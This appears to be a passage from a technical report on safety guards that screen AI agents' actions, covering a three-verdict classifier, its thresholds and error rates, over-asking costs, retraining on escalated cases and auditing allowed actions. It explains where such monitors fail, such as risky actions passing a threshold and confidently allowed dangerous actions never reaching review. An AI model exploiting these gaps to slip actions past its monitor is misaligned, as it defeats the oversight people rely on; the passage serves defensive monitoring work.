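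Only the user can resolve some doubts, such as which branches "old" refers to. SAFETY SENTRY, the guard with three verdicts, can return "ask" in these cases. Chen and colleagues trained it on 7,767 agent steps, about half from tasks on real software such as team chat, ticketing and medical records systems. Two language models labelled each step using 14 patterns. For example, they labelled a step "ask" if the payment amount was missing or the target was unclear, and "refuse" if it would leak data or destroy audit records. The researchers settled the models' disagreements and checked the whole test set.

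The guard refuses if "refuse" is its most probable verdict. Otherwise it compares the probabilities of "execute" and "ask":

$$q_E=\frac{p_E}{p_E+p_A}$$

It executes the action if $q_E$ is at least a threshold $\tau$, and asks otherwise. With $\tau=0.68$, probabilities of 0.50 for execute, 0.30 for ask and 0.20 for refuse give a $q_E$ of 0.625, so it asks. But with probabilities of 0.50, 0.05 and 0.45, $q_E$ is 0.91, so the action runs despite a 45% probability of refusal. A developer could fix this by escalating any action whose refusal probability exceeds a low limit.

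| Guard and test | Accuracy | Should refuse, and did | Should run, but asked | Should ask, but ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFETY SENTRY, familiar services | 91.0% | 92.7% | 5.1% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, familiar services | 72.7% | 82.1% | 13.5% | 14.8% |
| Same 4B model before training, familiar services | 52.0% | 56.1% | 23.0% | 47.0% |
| SAFETY SENTRY, new email service | 85.4% | 93.6% | 16.5% | 7.7% |

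The comparison favours SAFETY SENTRY because it learned the labelling rules from thousands of examples, while the other models had only a prompt. Chen and colleagues chose the threshold $\tau$ using the test set, but a value of 0.65 chosen on separate data gave almost the same accuracy.

At an over-asking rate of 5.1%, a session with 200 actions that should run without a prompt would produce about ten unnecessary questions. The same session on the new email service would produce 33. To limit prompts, a screen should ask the user only about the user's own intentions and send questions about policy or a command's effects to the large judge.

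The right threshold also varies with the stakes. The threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error was 0.78 for a password manager, 0.50 for a database service and 0.38 for a ticketing system.

SAFETY SENTRY also takes account of a user's recorded preferences. In paired cases where adding a preference changed the correct verdict, its accuracy was 88.4% without the preference and 87.0% with it, while Claude Opus 4.7's fell from 72.5% to 56.5%. When Chen and colleagues removed such examples from training, accuracy on cases with preferences fell from 87.5% to 74.3%.

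### Retraining on escalated cases

Every escalation produces a new label for a case that was difficult for the student, and retraining on these labels should reduce later escalations. *AgentTrust* tested a related idea in a simulated stream of actions. It turned some of the judge's verdicts into fixed rules and stored others as examples for the judge. Over the stream, the share of actions sent to the judge fell from 50% to 44%, and accuracy on the cases that fixed rules couldn't decide rose from 71% to 80%.

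Storing only the verdicts on which two judges agreed raised accuracy from 70% to 84%, while storing every verdict raised it by only 2 points. Copying the verdict from the most similar past action was right only about 58% of the time, because nearly identical actions often needed opposite verdicts. People should still check cases that depend on consent before those cases are added to the training set.

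Retraining only on escalated cases would teach the student that most actions are doubtful. Each training batch therefore also needs ordinary actions and older examples. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), which updates a text guard as new kinds of attack appear, tests the guard on familiar inputs after every update to check for forgetting.

Confidence should be checked in the same way as accuracy. In the Salesforce study by Zhang and colleagues, a student model trained on tool use and then on science questions had a calibration error of 0.51 on the science questions. The error was 0.13 when the confidence target was the student's own success rate.

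### Auditing the actions that the student allowed

Escalated cases don't include the dangerous actions that the student confidently allowed. If the student always treats "clean up" as permission to delete shared branches, none of those deletions will reach the judge, and retraining will never correct the error. The developer has to find such cases by reviewing a random sample of allowed actions.

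If the share of dangerous actions among those allowed is $r$, the chance of finding none in a random sample of $n$ is $(1-r)^n$. For $n=3{,}000$, this chance falls to 5% when $r$ is about 0.1%. An audit of 3,000 allowed actions that finds no dangerous ones therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that $r$ is below about 0.1%. In general, the upper limit after such a result is about $3/n$. If the audit of 3,000 finds one dangerous action, the limit rises to about 0.16%.

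Such a result can be less reassuring than it sounds. If only one action in a thousand is dangerous, a screen that allowed everything would have about a 5% chance of passing the same audit. A screen that missed 17% of dangerous actions would leave about 0.017% of allowed actions dangerous, and it would take about 17,600 clean reviews to show that the share was no higher than that.

As in the silent test, the developer can sample the riskier types of action more heavily and have people check some that both models allowed. The large judge can review a bigger sample after the actions have run, which adds no delay. A smaller sample of confident blocks should get the same review, because those don't reach the judge either.

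### When the policy, tools, agent or judge changes

A student that was accurate last month can become wrong without any change to its weights.

| Change | Immediate step | Before relying on the student again |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Send every action that the new rule could affect to the judge | Relabel stored actions under the new policy, replace the old labels and retrain |
| Tools | Escalate every call to a new or altered tool | Add harmless and dangerous uses of the tool to the training and test sets |
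| Agent | Watch for shifts in the share of actions that the student blocks or escalates | Recheck calibration and reset the thresholds on the new agent's actions |
| Judge | Keep the old version for escalations if possible | Run both versions on the same cases and relabel if they differ by more than rerun noise |

Guards that take the policy as part of their prompt, such as LPG, can avoid this retraining. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) traces this design to Llama Guard, whose prompt includes a replaceable list of hazards. It also notes that current guards of this kind take seconds per check without a graphics processor. A student that gets its policy this way also has to apply rules it wasn't trained on, which the specialised guard DynaGuard-8B did poorly.

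A new agent can change the mix of errors even when overall accuracy is stable. Chen and colleagues tested SAFETY SENTRY with two agent models and two software frameworks. Accuracy stayed between 88.4% and 90.5%, but the share of harmless actions that prompted a question ranged from 4.8% to 9.9%. Grotov and Malykh's failure predictor depends more on the agent. After training on Qwen's trajectories, it ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet's commands correctly 69% of the time, compared with 76% after training on Claude's own.

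The developer can easily miss a change of judge if the provider keeps the same name, but sending the judge the same few hundred actions every week would reveal a shift in its verdicts. If the new judge is better, the developer should use it to relabel the training data before retraining the student. The developer can then run the retrained student alongside the current one, without acting on its verdicts, until its errors are known, and should keep the old weights in case the new student does worse.
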